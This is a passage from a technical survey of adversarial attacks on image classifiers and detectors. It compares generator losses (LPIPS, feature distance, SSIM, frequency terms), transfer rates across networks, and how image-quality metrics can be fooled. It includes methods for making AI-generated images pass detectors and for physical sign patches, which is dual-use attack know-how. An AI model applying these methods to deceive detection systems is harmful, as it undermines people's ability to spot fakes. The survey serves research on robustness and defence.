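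This is good evidence that the images looked realistic, but weak evidence that the discriminator was the reason. The perturbations could change a pixel by at most 0.01, which is about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Many attacks might go unnoticed at that size, and the workers didn't rate images from a generator trained without a discriminator.

### PS-GAN: patches that are allowed to be visible

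An adversarial patch is a small picture that the attacker places on an image, or prints and sticks onto a real object. It doesn't have to be invisible, only unremarkable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, chose street signs for this reason, because people are used to seeing scribbles on them. Their method, PS-GAN, starts from an ordinary "seed" patch, such as a drawing of an aircraft carrier, and alters it until it fools the classifier. The loss is

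L_GAN + λ × ‖G(δ) − δ‖₂ + γ × L_adv

where δ is the seed patch and G(δ) the altered one. The attack term L_adv is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The discriminator judges the whole image with the patch in place, so it can penalise a patch that doesn't suit its surroundings. A separate step, outside the loss, finds the area that most influences a classifier's decision and puts the patch there.

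The middle term is an L2 distance between the new patch and the seed. Liu and colleagues introduce it to keep the patch harmonious with the image at the pixel and perceptual levels, but it doesn't involve the surrounding image. The discriminator is the only part of this loss that might be called perceptual.

The patches covered only about 1.5% of the image. On traffic signs, the classifier's accuracy was 89.5% without a patch, 85.6% with a seed patch and 12.5% with an adversarial one. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 87.6%, 67.6% and 25.0%, so the seed patch alone, an unaltered picture of a piece of fruit or a baseball, accounted for about a third of the drop. When Liu and colleagues loosened the constraint on the patch, accuracy fell to 1.5% on the signs and 4.7% on the photographs, but the patches became visibly more distorted.

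They also printed four patches and photographed them on a real "Speed Limit 20" sign from several distances and angles. The classifier's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. They use example images rather than human ratings to show that the patches look natural.

Later papers on patch attacks measure visibility numerically. *IAP* (2025), which presents an optimisation-based attack, reports SSIM and LPIPS for the patch area and for the whole image. One early patch method has an SSIM of 0.82 over the whole image but only 0.01 within the patch area. The whole-image score can be high even when the patch is obvious, because it averages over a large, unchanged background.

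### Recent generators trained with LPIPS

Two recent generators, *NullSwap* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and *ID-Eraser* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026), use LPIPS directly in training. Both protect a photograph of a face by altering it so that face-swapping software can't extract the person's identity. They attack face recognisers, which turn a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both combine an attack term, which makes the embeddings of the original and altered faces less similar, with three terms that keep the picture looking natural.

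| Loss term | Weight in NullSwap | Weight in ID-Eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise squared error | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS | 1.2 (AlexNet features) | 1.0 (VGG features) |
| Discriminator | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attack on identity | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The conflict described above is mildest here, because AlexNet and VGG are general image classifiers, while the attack uses face recognisers.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues added LPIPS because squared error penalizes blur and lost fine detail only lightly. As printed, their formula and the one in ID-Eraser leave out the learned channel weights. Without those weights, LPIPS is essentially the feature reconstruction loss summed over several layers. The loss weights in the table are hard to compare because the terms differ in typical size, so an attack weight of 0.08 doesn't mean the attack has little influence.

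ID-Eraser shows that a generator can lose pixel accuracy when LPIPS is weighted heavily in the loss. Luo and colleagues compared it with four earlier protection methods, which mostly add perturbations to the pixels. ID-Eraser had the best LPIPS, 0.020 against 0.035 for the runner-up, and the best SSIM by a small margin. But it had the worst peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error on which higher is better. Its PSNR was 32.1 decibels against 37.5 for the best method, which means about three and a half times the squared error. NullSwap, in its own comparison with the same four methods, came first on all three measures, so using LPIPS doesn't have to mean a large pixel error.

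Neither comparison shows how much LPIPS contributes, because the methods also differ in architecture and in how they attack. In their ablation study, Luo and colleagues swap the face recogniser that supplies the identity features but keep the loss terms the same. It is also somewhat circular to train a generator to reduce LPIPS and then present its low LPIPS as evidence of quality.

A generator can do well on LPIPS without training on it. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Tricker to make AI-generated images pass as real. Its only similarity term is the pixel-wise root mean squared error. Averaged over four detectors, its LPIPS was 0.041, compared with 0.188 and 0.154 for two per-image attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16. Giving the similarity term more weight had the usual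 trade-off of closer images but lower success, which fell from about 99% to about 82%. With a low weight, success stayed near 100% for all three architectures tested, but pixel accuracy differed substantially.

### Changing only the loss, in per-image attacks

Per-image attacks make it easier to isolate the effect of the loss, because the attacker can change the distance measure and keep the same optimiser. However, their results are only indirect evidence about generators.

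Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, first tested whether L2 distance agrees with human judgement. He asked 165 people to judge whether images had been tampered with, using 20 originals and 800 adversarial versions from four attacks. One attack was clearly better than another by L2, but people found their images about equally suspicious. In one pair of adversarial squirrel pictures, one version had a visible patch of wrong colour on the animal's neck, yet the other version's L2 distance was nearly three times as large.

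Quan then designed a perceptual loss by hand instead of using a loss network. It sorts pixels into edges, textures and smooth areas, and takes these categories into account when measuring distortion. With the same two optimisers and the same number of queries to the classifier, it visibly reduced the faint traces of a second picture that the L2 versions left in the background.

*DASH* (2025) combines the outputs of several existing attacks, each of which works within an Lp limit. It learns a weight for each one by minimising misclassification loss and perceptual distortion together. The perceptual term therefore only affects the choice among perturbations that pixel-based attacks have already found.

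Pochimireddy and colleagues replaced the usual Lp limit with a minimum SSIM. Their perturbations fell mainly on the parts of the image that mattered most to the classifier's decision, and matched those areas two to three times as precisely as perturbations under Lp limits. The SSIM formula may explain this, because the same noise lowers SSIM less where the image already has a lot of contrast, and in many photographs the object has more contrast than its background.

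## What happens when feature distance is used as the attack itself?

In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) created adversarial examples by maximising feature distance, the kind of distance that image-restoration networks minimise. Many vision systems reuse features that a network first learned from ImageNet, so a perturbation that badly distorts those features should mislead many of these systems, whatever their task.

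### Reversing a perceptual metric

Their attack, the neural representation distortion method (NRDM), works on one image at a time. It looks for the adversarial image x′ that maximises

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ gives the features at a middle layer of VGG-16 and ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker first adds random noise to x, because at the clean image itself the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction to move in. After that, the attack works like the iterative fast gradient sign method, except that each step increases the feature distance instead of the classifier's error.

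The loss contains no class label, so the attack also works on systems that don't classify whole images. With pixel changes limited to 16 out of 255, it cut the accuracy score of RetinaNet, an object detector, from 53.8 to 5.2 out of 100. SegNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene, went from labelling 79.7% of pixels correctly to 32.6%.

On ordinary classification, NRDM examples made with VGG-16 cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 95.3% to 5.1%. The best rival attack, which directly raises the classifier's error, cut it to 12.9%. The rival did better against a classifier trained partly on adversarial examples from several other models, leaving its accuracy at 56.3%, compared with 75.3% for NRDM.

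Naseer and colleagues also measured feature distance during a standard iterative attack. As the attack ran for more steps on one classifier, the feature distance shrank and the examples transferred less well to another. A version with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, maintained both feature distance and transfer. This fits the idea that greater feature distance improves transfer, although both might fall simply because the attack overfits the classifier it runs on.

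### Distance or angle

Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), trained a generator on nearly the same quantity. Their method, LTP, clips the generator's output to within ε of the clean image and trains the generator to increase

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

The following year, in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to minimise the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

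Suppose a layer has only two features, and the clean image gives (3, 4).

| Adversarial features | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 7.07 | 0 |

The features (6, 8) are double the clean ones. Doubling is a large change under LTP's loss and no change under BIA's. It may also have little effect on the predicted label. If the remaining layers had no constant terms, doubling the features would double every class score and leave the label unchanged.

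Many layers output no negative numbers, which rules out (4, −3). With a third feature, however, moving from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 5) also gives a distance of 7.07 and a cosine of 0. To reach a cosine of 0 in such a layer, the perturbation has to switch off every active feature and switch on others.

In practice, LTP doesn't seem to increase feature distance only by scaling the features. Nakka and Salzmann observed that its perturbations strongly affect a few filters and suppress the others or leave them unchanged, which changes the direction of the feature vector as well as its length. In the example, raising only the second feature from 4 to 14 gives a distance of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.91.

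### Comparing outputs instead of features

The generator in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, known as CDA, also compares the clean and adversarial images, but at the classifier's output. Let a and a′ be the lists of class scores for the two images, before the classifier converts them to probabilities. CDA trains its generator to maximise

cross-entropy(a′ − a, y)

where y is the class of the clean image, for which the classifier's own prediction is good enough. The paper calls this relativistic cross-entropy, because it depends on how far the scores have moved from their clean values.

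One advantage of the relativistic version is a larger gradient at the start of training. If a two-class classifier gives a clean photograph a score of 10 for "panda" and 4 for "gibbon", the probability of "panda" is 0.9975. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the panda score is that probability minus 1, or −0.0025, which gives the generator very little to learn from. The relativistic version starts from a score difference of 0 for each class, which gives a probability of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.5, about 200 times as large.

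The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points over ordinary cross-entropy when the generator was trained on paintings against ResNet-152. GAP, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, avoids much of the same problem by using the logarithm of the cross-entropy in its attack term, which enlarges the gradient when the cross-entropy is small.

CDA still depends on the classifier's final scores, and Nakka and Salzmann argue that this ties a generator too closely to the surrogate. For each method, they trained one generator against each of five ImageNet classifiers, with a limit of 10, and measured fooling rates on 5,000 photographs. The table gives averages over the five classifiers.

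| Generator | Loss computed on | Classifier used in training | The other four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | class scores | 98.7% | 73.5% |
| CDA | change in class scores | 99.5% | 76.5% |
| LTP | middle-layer features | 99.6% | 86.8% |

All three nearly always fool the classifier they trained against, so the benefit of the feature loss is in transfer to other classifiers. Its advantage over CDA was about 14 points with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate but under 3 with Inception-v3.

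LTP also worked against object detectors, although it was trained only against classifiers. With the limit at 16, the average score of four detectors fell from 62.7 to 9.3, compared with about 14.5 for GAP and CDA. But like NRDM, LTP did poorly against adversarially trained classifiers. It raised the error rate of one such classifier by only 3.3 points, compared with 5.8 for GAP.

### Why the middle layers?

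To explain the transfer, Nakka and Salzmann generated images that strongly activate individual filters in several classifiers. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, and filters near the output to whole objects. Filters in the middle layers responded mostly to textures and looked similar across networks. A perturbation that disrupts texture filters in one classifier should therefore disrupt similar filters in another, so that later layers can't process the resulting features correctly.

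Early and late layers worked less well as targets than middle layers. Attacks on early layers needed a larger perturbation. Attacks on late layers succeeded against the surrogate but transferred poorly, as one would expect if late-layer features are specific to the network and its classes.

If middle-layer features are general, a generator shouldn't need to train on photographs like the ones it will attack. Nakka and Salzmann tested this by training on other kinds of image. With comics, the average fooling rate on ImageNet photographs was 90.8%, and with paintings it was 87.8%. (These averages include the surrogates themselves.) With chest X-rays it dropped to 62.0%, still well above the roughly 41% for GAP and CDA. In a harder test, the surrogate was also trained only on X-rays, and LTP reached 60.4% while CDA reached 34.5%. So the middle layers are more general than the output, but they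 still depend on the kind of image.

To choose the layer, Nakka and Salzmann trained a generator on each of about five blocks in a network and compared the results. The best layer was the same whichever classifier they attacked afterwards, so an attacker who can't test on the real target could choose the layer using another classifier. In VGG-16, they chose the first convolution of the fourth block. NRDM uses the convolution immediately before it, the last one in the third block.

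The sweep covers only single layers, and the paper acknowledges that a combination might do better. NRDM had gained little from using several layers, but it is a per-image attack.

BIA, which Zhang and colleagues describe as disrupting "low-level features", is meant to be similarly general. Its generator is trained only on ImageNet and then attacks classifiers for unknown tasks. They also propose two variants to narrow the gap between ImageNet and the target's domain, one that changes the training data and one that changes the surrogate. Their methods beat earlier ones by up to 7.7% on average on coarse-grained tasks, and by up to 25.9% on fine-grained ones, where the classes differ only in detail.

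### Comparing patches instead of whole feature maps

A distance or cosine loss rewards the generator for moving an image's features away from their clean values but doesn't specify a direction. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds a direction by using other parts of the same photograph. Its method, LPD-Attack, is meant for scenes with several objects and for classifiers that list all of them.

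In a photograph of a person next to a bicycle, LPD-Attack's loss pushes the adversarial image's features at the person's head away from the clean features at that position. It also pulls them towards the clean features at other positions, such as the bicycle's tyre. Contrastive learning, a way of training networks without labels, uses the same kind of loss with the roles reversed, pulling matching items together and pushing the rest apart.

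The positions come from the layout of the image, so the method needs no object labels or outlines. A second term compares the whole feature maps, much as LTP does. Aich and colleagues compute both terms at several middle layers, partly because they object to LTP's manual choice of one layer for every surrogate. They report better transfer overall than GAP, CDA and LTP for generators trained on multi-object scenes. Their loss was designed for such scenes, so the result may not extend to photographs of a single object.

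### Features from networks that never saw labels

LTP's late layers may transfer poorly because the surrogate learned to sort images into particular classes. Networks trained without labels might not have this problem. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator called dSVA against two such networks, DINO and MAE. DINO, which learns by comparing images, responds more to overall shape, while MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, responds more to local texture.

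DINO and MAE are both vision transformers, which split an image into patches. At every layer, a transformer computes a "query" and a "key" for each patch, and compares queries with keys to set how much information each patch takes from the others. dSVA minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial images' keys in DINO and between their queries in MAE, weighting the two terms equally. Unlike LTP, it uses a late layer, the second to last.

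Wu and colleagues also multiply the features by a map of the regions that the transformer attends to most, so that changes there count for more. They scale the map by 100, but this has no effect in the formula as printed, because the factor multiplies both sets of features and cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

Their comparison used 1,000 photographs and a limit of 10. The table gives the average fooling rate on six convolutional networks and five transformers. ViT-B/16 is a transformer trained with labels, and it has the same architecture as the DINO and MAE models.

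| Generator | Trained against | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 41.0% |
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 83.9% | 22.9% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16 | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16 | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% |

Using both networks clearly helps. But when CDA also trains against a transformer, it ties with dSVA on transformer targets, even though CDA's loss uses no intermediate features. Much of dSVA's advantage over the usual versions of CDA and BIA on these targets may therefore come from its surrogates' architecture. On convolutional networks, dSVA still leads the transformer-trained CDA by 7 points.

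BIA does worst of all against the same transformer. A feature loss needs a suitable layer, and one that works in a convolutional network may have no good equivalent in a transformer. CDA avoids this problem when switching surrogates because its loss uses class scores, which mean the same thing in both.

### Moving towards a chosen image

All of these losses are untargeted. Lei and colleagues use a feature loss for a targeted attack on pretrained encoders, which are public networks that turn images into features for other people's classifiers. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know what classifier someone has built on it, so there is no target label to aim for. The threat image xₜ takes its place, and the generator learns to minimise

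2 × ‖E(x′) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂

where E is the encoder. Lei and colleagues call the second term a "visual-level consistency loss", although it is an ordinary pixel-wise distance. If the first term reaches zero, any classifier that uses only the encoder's features must give x′ the same label as the threat image. In the earlier example, if the threat image has features (4, −3), the generator has to bring the features to that point, whereas LTP's loss would accept any distant point.

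Lei and colleagues attacked ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When the attacker and the classifier both used CIFAR-10, nearly every image received the threat image's label. With a classifier for a different set of animal pictures, the share that did averaged 60.8% across the encoders, ranging from 21% to 98%. Training the generator on a third set of photographs raised that average to 88.6%. These figures measure transfer between datasets and tasks, but the attacker still needs the exact encoder.

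*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* takes a related approach. Its generator extracts features from a target image with objectives that don't refer to classes, so it can target classes it wasn't trained on.

### Transfer rates in the 2026 benchmark

The broadest comparison is the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. It uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255, and thirteen targets: four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The table gives the average success rate for each group.

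| Generator | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.2% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| CDA | 97.7% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| dSVA | 84.5% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |

LTP has the best overall average of the seven generation-based attacks. Four of the others average between 43% and 52%. One of these, the Attentive-Diversity Attack, rewards varied outputs and averages 44%. LTP also does slightly better than the best per-image attack on features, which averages 71.6%. The strongest per-image attack of any kind reaches 91.2%, so an attacker who cares only about transfer and has time to optimise each image would do better with a per-image attack.

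The defence averages combine very different results. LTP succeeded on 97.3% of images against a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, but on only 41.1% against an adversarially trained classifier. Most of the 41.1% probably comes from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, since a basic iterative attack that hardly transfers scored 39.7% on the same classifier.

The benchmark ranks dSVA below CDA, while most of Wu and colleagues' results rank it above. The two studies use different budgets, mostly different targets and possibly different surrogates. The benchmark uses ResNet-50 by default, but dSVA is designed to train against DINO and MAE, and the generator results don't specify each method's surrogate. These results are better evidence about complete attacks than about losses. Neither study includes both LTP and BIA, so they don't show whether distance or cosine similarity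 works better.

### What keeps the perturbation small

Apart from the pixel term of Lei and colleagues, none of these losses rewards the generator for keeping the image close to the original. In LTP, only the limit of 10 keeps it close. Once the raw output at a pixel is past the limit, a larger change alters neither the clipped image nor the loss, so the loss does not push the change back down. When this happens at most pixels, the perturbation has nearly the full permitted strength across the image.

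The loss does influence the pattern. Nakka and Salzmann show examples in which LTP's unclipped outputs keep a photograph's content better than those of GAP and CDA. But the attacker uses the clipped images, and the clipping limit is the same for all three methods. Raising it from 10 to 16, as the benchmark does, allows about two and a half times as much squared pixel error under any of these losses.

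The name "perceptual" can be misleading here. NRDM maximises a feature distance in VGG-16, the network that Johnson and colleagues used for their perceptual loss. It therefore looks for the perturbations within the budget that are most visible as measured by such a loss. How visible they are to people depends on how well the features match human vision, but there is no reason to expect a cleaner image from this attack.

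## Which losses give results that look better and are statistically closer to clean images?

Adding a perceptual loss to a per-image attack can make the images look better at about the same success rate. The evidence for generators is much weaker, because most comparisons change the architecture or the attack along with the loss. The answer also depends on how quality is measured. Some measures compare each adversarial image with its original, others compare a set of adversarial images with a set of clean ones, and an attack can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

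### Scores for a single image

The most direct test is to ask people, but the result depends on what they are shown and asked. Xiao and colleagues put each AdvGAN image next to its original and asked which looked more realistic. A user study in *Latent Transfer Attack* showed one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. Viewers might notice a slight colour shift in the first study but miss it in the second, where they have no original to compare it with. The eight participants in the second study called 91.5% of the clean photographs original, so an undetectable attack's images would also be called original about 91.5% of the time.

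L2 distance and PSNR are easy to compute, but they can be nearly the same for a readable image and a ruined one. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows two adversarial versions of the same handwritten digit, one unrecognisable and the other easy to read. Their L2 distances are 2.69 and 2.67, and their L∞ distances are also almost equal. Their SSIM scores, which compare brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, are further apart, at 0.39 and 0.58.

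However, SSIM doesn't always do better than L2. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) compared several metrics with human judgements from a public dataset. Each person saw a reference image and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the reference. The table gives each metric's agreement with those choices.

| Metric | All 36,344 cases | 12,227 cases where everyone agreed |
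|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| LPIPS (VGG features) | 68.1% | 89.8% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet features) | 69.8% | 92.4% |

No metric could reach 100% in the first column, because people often disagreed with each other. LPIPS, the weighted distance between network features, is clearly the best of the three, while SSIM is about level with L2. But the LPIPS weights were fitted to judgements from the same dataset, although not to these cases. The distortions also came from ordinary image processing, such as deblurring and colourisation, so a metric that agrees well with people here may not do so on adversarial images.

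### Scores for a set of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a classifier, Inception-v3. For each set, it uses the average of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The distance is

‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on adversarial images, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

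FID compares the set of generated images with the set of originals, not each image with its own original, so a generator that returned the same photographs in a different order would have a perfect FID of 0.

FIDs from different papers are also hard to compare, partly because small sets of images tend to give higher values. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, report an FID of 45.5 on ImageNet for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, with a limit of 8 out of 255. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, used the same attack and limit, but their rescaled scores correspond to FIDs between 1.8 and 9.6, depending on the classifier attacked.

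FID uses Inception-v3's features, so attacking that network may raise FID without making the images look any worse to people. PGD had an FID of 9.6 when it attacked Inception-v3 and 8.6 when it attacked a close relative, Inception-ResNet v2, but only 1.8 to 4.0 against the other three classifiers. Other differences between the classifiers could also contribute to this gap.

*Latent Transfer Attack* computes a frequency spectrum for each perturbation, which separates gradual changes across the image from changes between neighbouring pixels. A Fourier transform splits the perturbation into waves, and averaging the squared strength of all waves with about the same frequency gives a single curve. A uniform brightening has all its energy at frequency zero, and a one-pixel checkerboard has all of it at the highest frequency. The spectrum can reveal a regular pattern too faint to see, but it discards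 position, so the same noise counts equally in a clear sky, where people would notice it, and in grass, where they might not.

Another test is to train a detector to tell adversarial images from clean ones and measure its accuracy on new images. Accuracy well above 50% on an equal mix shows that the two sets differ, though perhaps in ways that people can't see. Accuracy near 50% may only mean that the detector is weak. AdvGAN's discriminator can't serve as this test, because the generator was trained to fool it. There is little evidence on how the choice of loss affects detection. The closest evidence comes from the attack on systems that share sensor data, where training with a discriminator helped against one defence that looked for tampering.

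### LPIPS can be fooled

LPIPS gets its features from a classifier, and classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that metrics built on such features are also vulnerable.

Ghildyal and Liu tested whether perturbing an image can reverse a metric's judgement of which of two distorted images is closer to a reference. They used cases where everyone had agreed on the closer image, and perturbed that image to try to make the metric score it as further away than the other. Their iterative attack could change each pixel value by at most about 4 out of 255, which they judged imperceptible. A second attack changed only one pixel. The table shows how often each attack reversed a judgement that the metric had got right.

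| Metric | Iterative attack | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet features) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG features) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is also a learned metric, yet it resisted the iterative attack slightly better than L2, so network features don't necessarily make a metric this fragile. The one-pixel results probably overstate the risk for full-size photographs, because these images were only 64 pixels wide.

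Switching to a different metric helps only partly. When Ghildyal and Liu ran 20 steps of the iterative attack against LPIPS with AlexNet features, the resulting images also reversed 35% of the correct judgements of LPIPS with VGG features, 21% of SSIM's and 8% of L2's. *E-LPIPS* (2019) proposes a more robust version that averages LPIPS over random shifts, flips and colour changes. It did somewhat better than ordinary LPIPS with VGG features in this test, with 26% of its correct judgements reversed. When the attack displaced pixels instead of changing their values, it did worse, with 21% reversed against 6% for ordinary LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) reports that DreamSim, a more recent metric, is also vulnerable, because tiny perturbations can make it give large distances for images that look identical.

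These attacks all find images that look alike but are far apart according to the metric. Training a generator on LPIPS does the opposite, encouraging visible changes that LPIPS scores as small. The same weakness probably makes those changes possible, but these experiments don't test that.

An attack meant only to fool a classifier can also distort a metric's scores. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, attacked a VGG classifier and made controls by adding each perturbation to the wrong photograph. The controls had similar-looking noise but rarely fooled the classifier. With VGG features, LPIPS distances from the original photographs were noticeably larger for the real adversarial images than for the controls. With AlexNet features, the difference nearly disappeared for PGD, but it remained for attacks that limit how much brightness moves across the image instead of how much each pixel changes.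 The control isn't perfect, because a perturbation made for one photograph may be more visible on another. Still, LPIPS with VGG features is a poor choice for judging a generator trained against VGG, because it could make the generator's images seem worse than they look.

### Adding SSIM to an existing attack

To test the effect of the loss alone, researchers would train the same generator architecture twice, once with a pixel-wise similarity term and once with a perceptual one. They would adjust the loss weights until both versions fooled the target equally often under the same perturbation budget, then compare the images. A brief search found no such experiment, although one may exist. Studies of per-image attacks come closer to this kind of controlled comparison.

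Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, took existing attacks and changed the objective to

attack term + λ × (SSIM − T)

which the attack maximises. T is the SSIM that the attacker wants, and λ adjusts itself at every step. If the SSIM is below T, λ rises and image quality counts for more. If it is above T, λ falls and the attack counts for more. An image that is easy to attack can therefore stay cleaner than a difficult one. A trained generator can't make this adjustment for each new image.

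The table compares three attacks with their modified versions, matched as closely as possible on success. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum, DIM randomly transforms the image before each step, and TI-DIM also smooths the gradient. Success is averaged over three classifiers whose gradients the attacks did not use.

| Attack | Success | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
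|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| MI-FGSM with SSIM | 81.9% | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| DIM | 86.6% | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| DIM with SSIM | 85.5% | 0.972 | 0.134 |
| TI-DIM | 82.3% | 0.876 | 0.213 |
| TI-DIM with SSIM | 80.2% | 0.974 | 0.119 |

SSIM improves greatly in every pair, but this is weak evidence of better quality because the attack was optimising SSIM. An optimiser can raise a score by improving the image or by exploiting whatever the score doesn't measure. LPIPS is a better test because it wasn't part of the objective. It fell by about half for DIM and by 44% for TI-DIM, so those images probably did improve. For MI-FGSM, it fell by only 10%, although the SSIM term had removed 80% of the gap to a perfect SSIM, so judging by SSIM alone would greatly overestimate that improvement.

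The same caution applies to ID-Eraser and other generators trained with LPIPS. Computing LPIPS with a different network makes the test more independent, but human ratings are even safer.

The table's comparison isn't fully controlled. The original attacks have a pixel limit of 8, while Yang and colleagues varied T for the modified ones, so the pairs match on success but not necessarily on budget. The modified attacks also use a different optimiser, Adam. To separate the effect of Adam from that of the SSIM term, they ran MI-FGSM with Adam but without the term. Adding the term with a fixed λ gave a better trade-off between success and quality, and letting λ adjust improved it further.

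### Hiding the perturbation in fine detail

SSAH, the attack of Luo, Lin and colleagues, uses frequency instead of SSIM. Its similarity term is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

where φ removes the fine detail from an image and leaves a coarse version. The particular filter they use, the Haar wavelet, in effect replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average. Raising all four pixels in a block by 10 changes the coarse image, so it adds to the loss. Raising two by 10 and lowering the other two by 10 leaves the average the same and costs nothing.

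The reasoning is that people notice changes to smooth areas and overall structure more than changes to edges and busy textures. The loss term doesn't distinguish a fine pattern in the sky from one in a tree, but the perturbations moved to edges and complex textures as the attack ran.

SSAH's attack term is a feature-separation loss, which makes the adversarial image's features less like the clean image's and more like those of the most different image in the batch. SSA is SSAH without the frequency term. The table compares SSAH and SSA on ImageNet with two older attacks: Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and PerC-AL, which measures colour differences on a scale designed to match human vision.

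| Attack | Success | L2 | FID | Change to coarse image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.3% | 1.51 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 4.35 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
| SSA | 98.6% | 2.34 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.0% | 1.81 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The attack with the smallest L2 distance has the worst FID. PerC-AL, which uses a perceptual loss, has only a slightly better FID, even though its pixel changes are much larger. However, Luo and colleagues set the Carlini and Wagner attack to aim for a very confident misclassification, which probably makes the perturbation larger than it needs to be just to change the label.

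SSAH adds a frequency term to SSA. The term reduced the change to the coarse image, which it directly penalises, by 94%, but reduced FID by only 16%. SSA already had most of SSAH's advantage over the older attacks. Changing how SSA weights its two feature similarities reduced FID by more than the frequency term did, from 5.83 to 4.63. So the attack term can matter as much for image quality as the similarity term, although there are no human ratings to confirm the FID results.

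*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives another example of the attack term's influence. The attack targets detectors that decide whether AI made an image by running it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. One version of the attack computes its loss on the code and the other on the pixels. With the same budget and the detector at the same low accuracy, LPIPS was about 0.24 for the code loss and 0.38 for the pixel loss. SSIM was about 0.96 for both, so it did not show this difference. LPIPS was not fully reliable either, because it gave low distances to JPEG-compressed images with significant artefacts.

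### Large pixel changes that look natural

Attacks that work through a generative model often change the pixels a lot and still produce better-looking images than attacks that add noise. *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold* (2021) alters the internal code of a face generator so that a detector accepts its fake faces as real. Its images had more than twice the mean squared error of images from the fast gradient sign method (0.009 against 0.004) and a lower SSIM (0.89 against 0.93), but a better LPIPS (0.12 against 0.51). When 100 people each judged 100 sets of images, they always chose the altered-code version as most similar to the reference. A unanimous result over 10,000 choices is surprising, since raters usually make a few careless mistakes, but the preference was clearly strong.

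An autoencoder can produce a large pixel error even without an attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA) starts from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Encoding and decoding the photographs gave a PSNR of 26.0 decibels, almost the same as the 25.9 of GI-FGSM, an ordinary pixel-based attack, so the squared error was about the same. But the reconstructed photographs were much closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS, at 0.12 compared with 0.32 for GI-FGSM.

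The paper's user study tested whether people agree. The table gives results for four attacks, with success rates averaged over nine classifiers, including the surrogate. P2FA attacks intermediate features, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

| Attack | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Judged original by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.9 | 0.232 | 121 | 11.5% |
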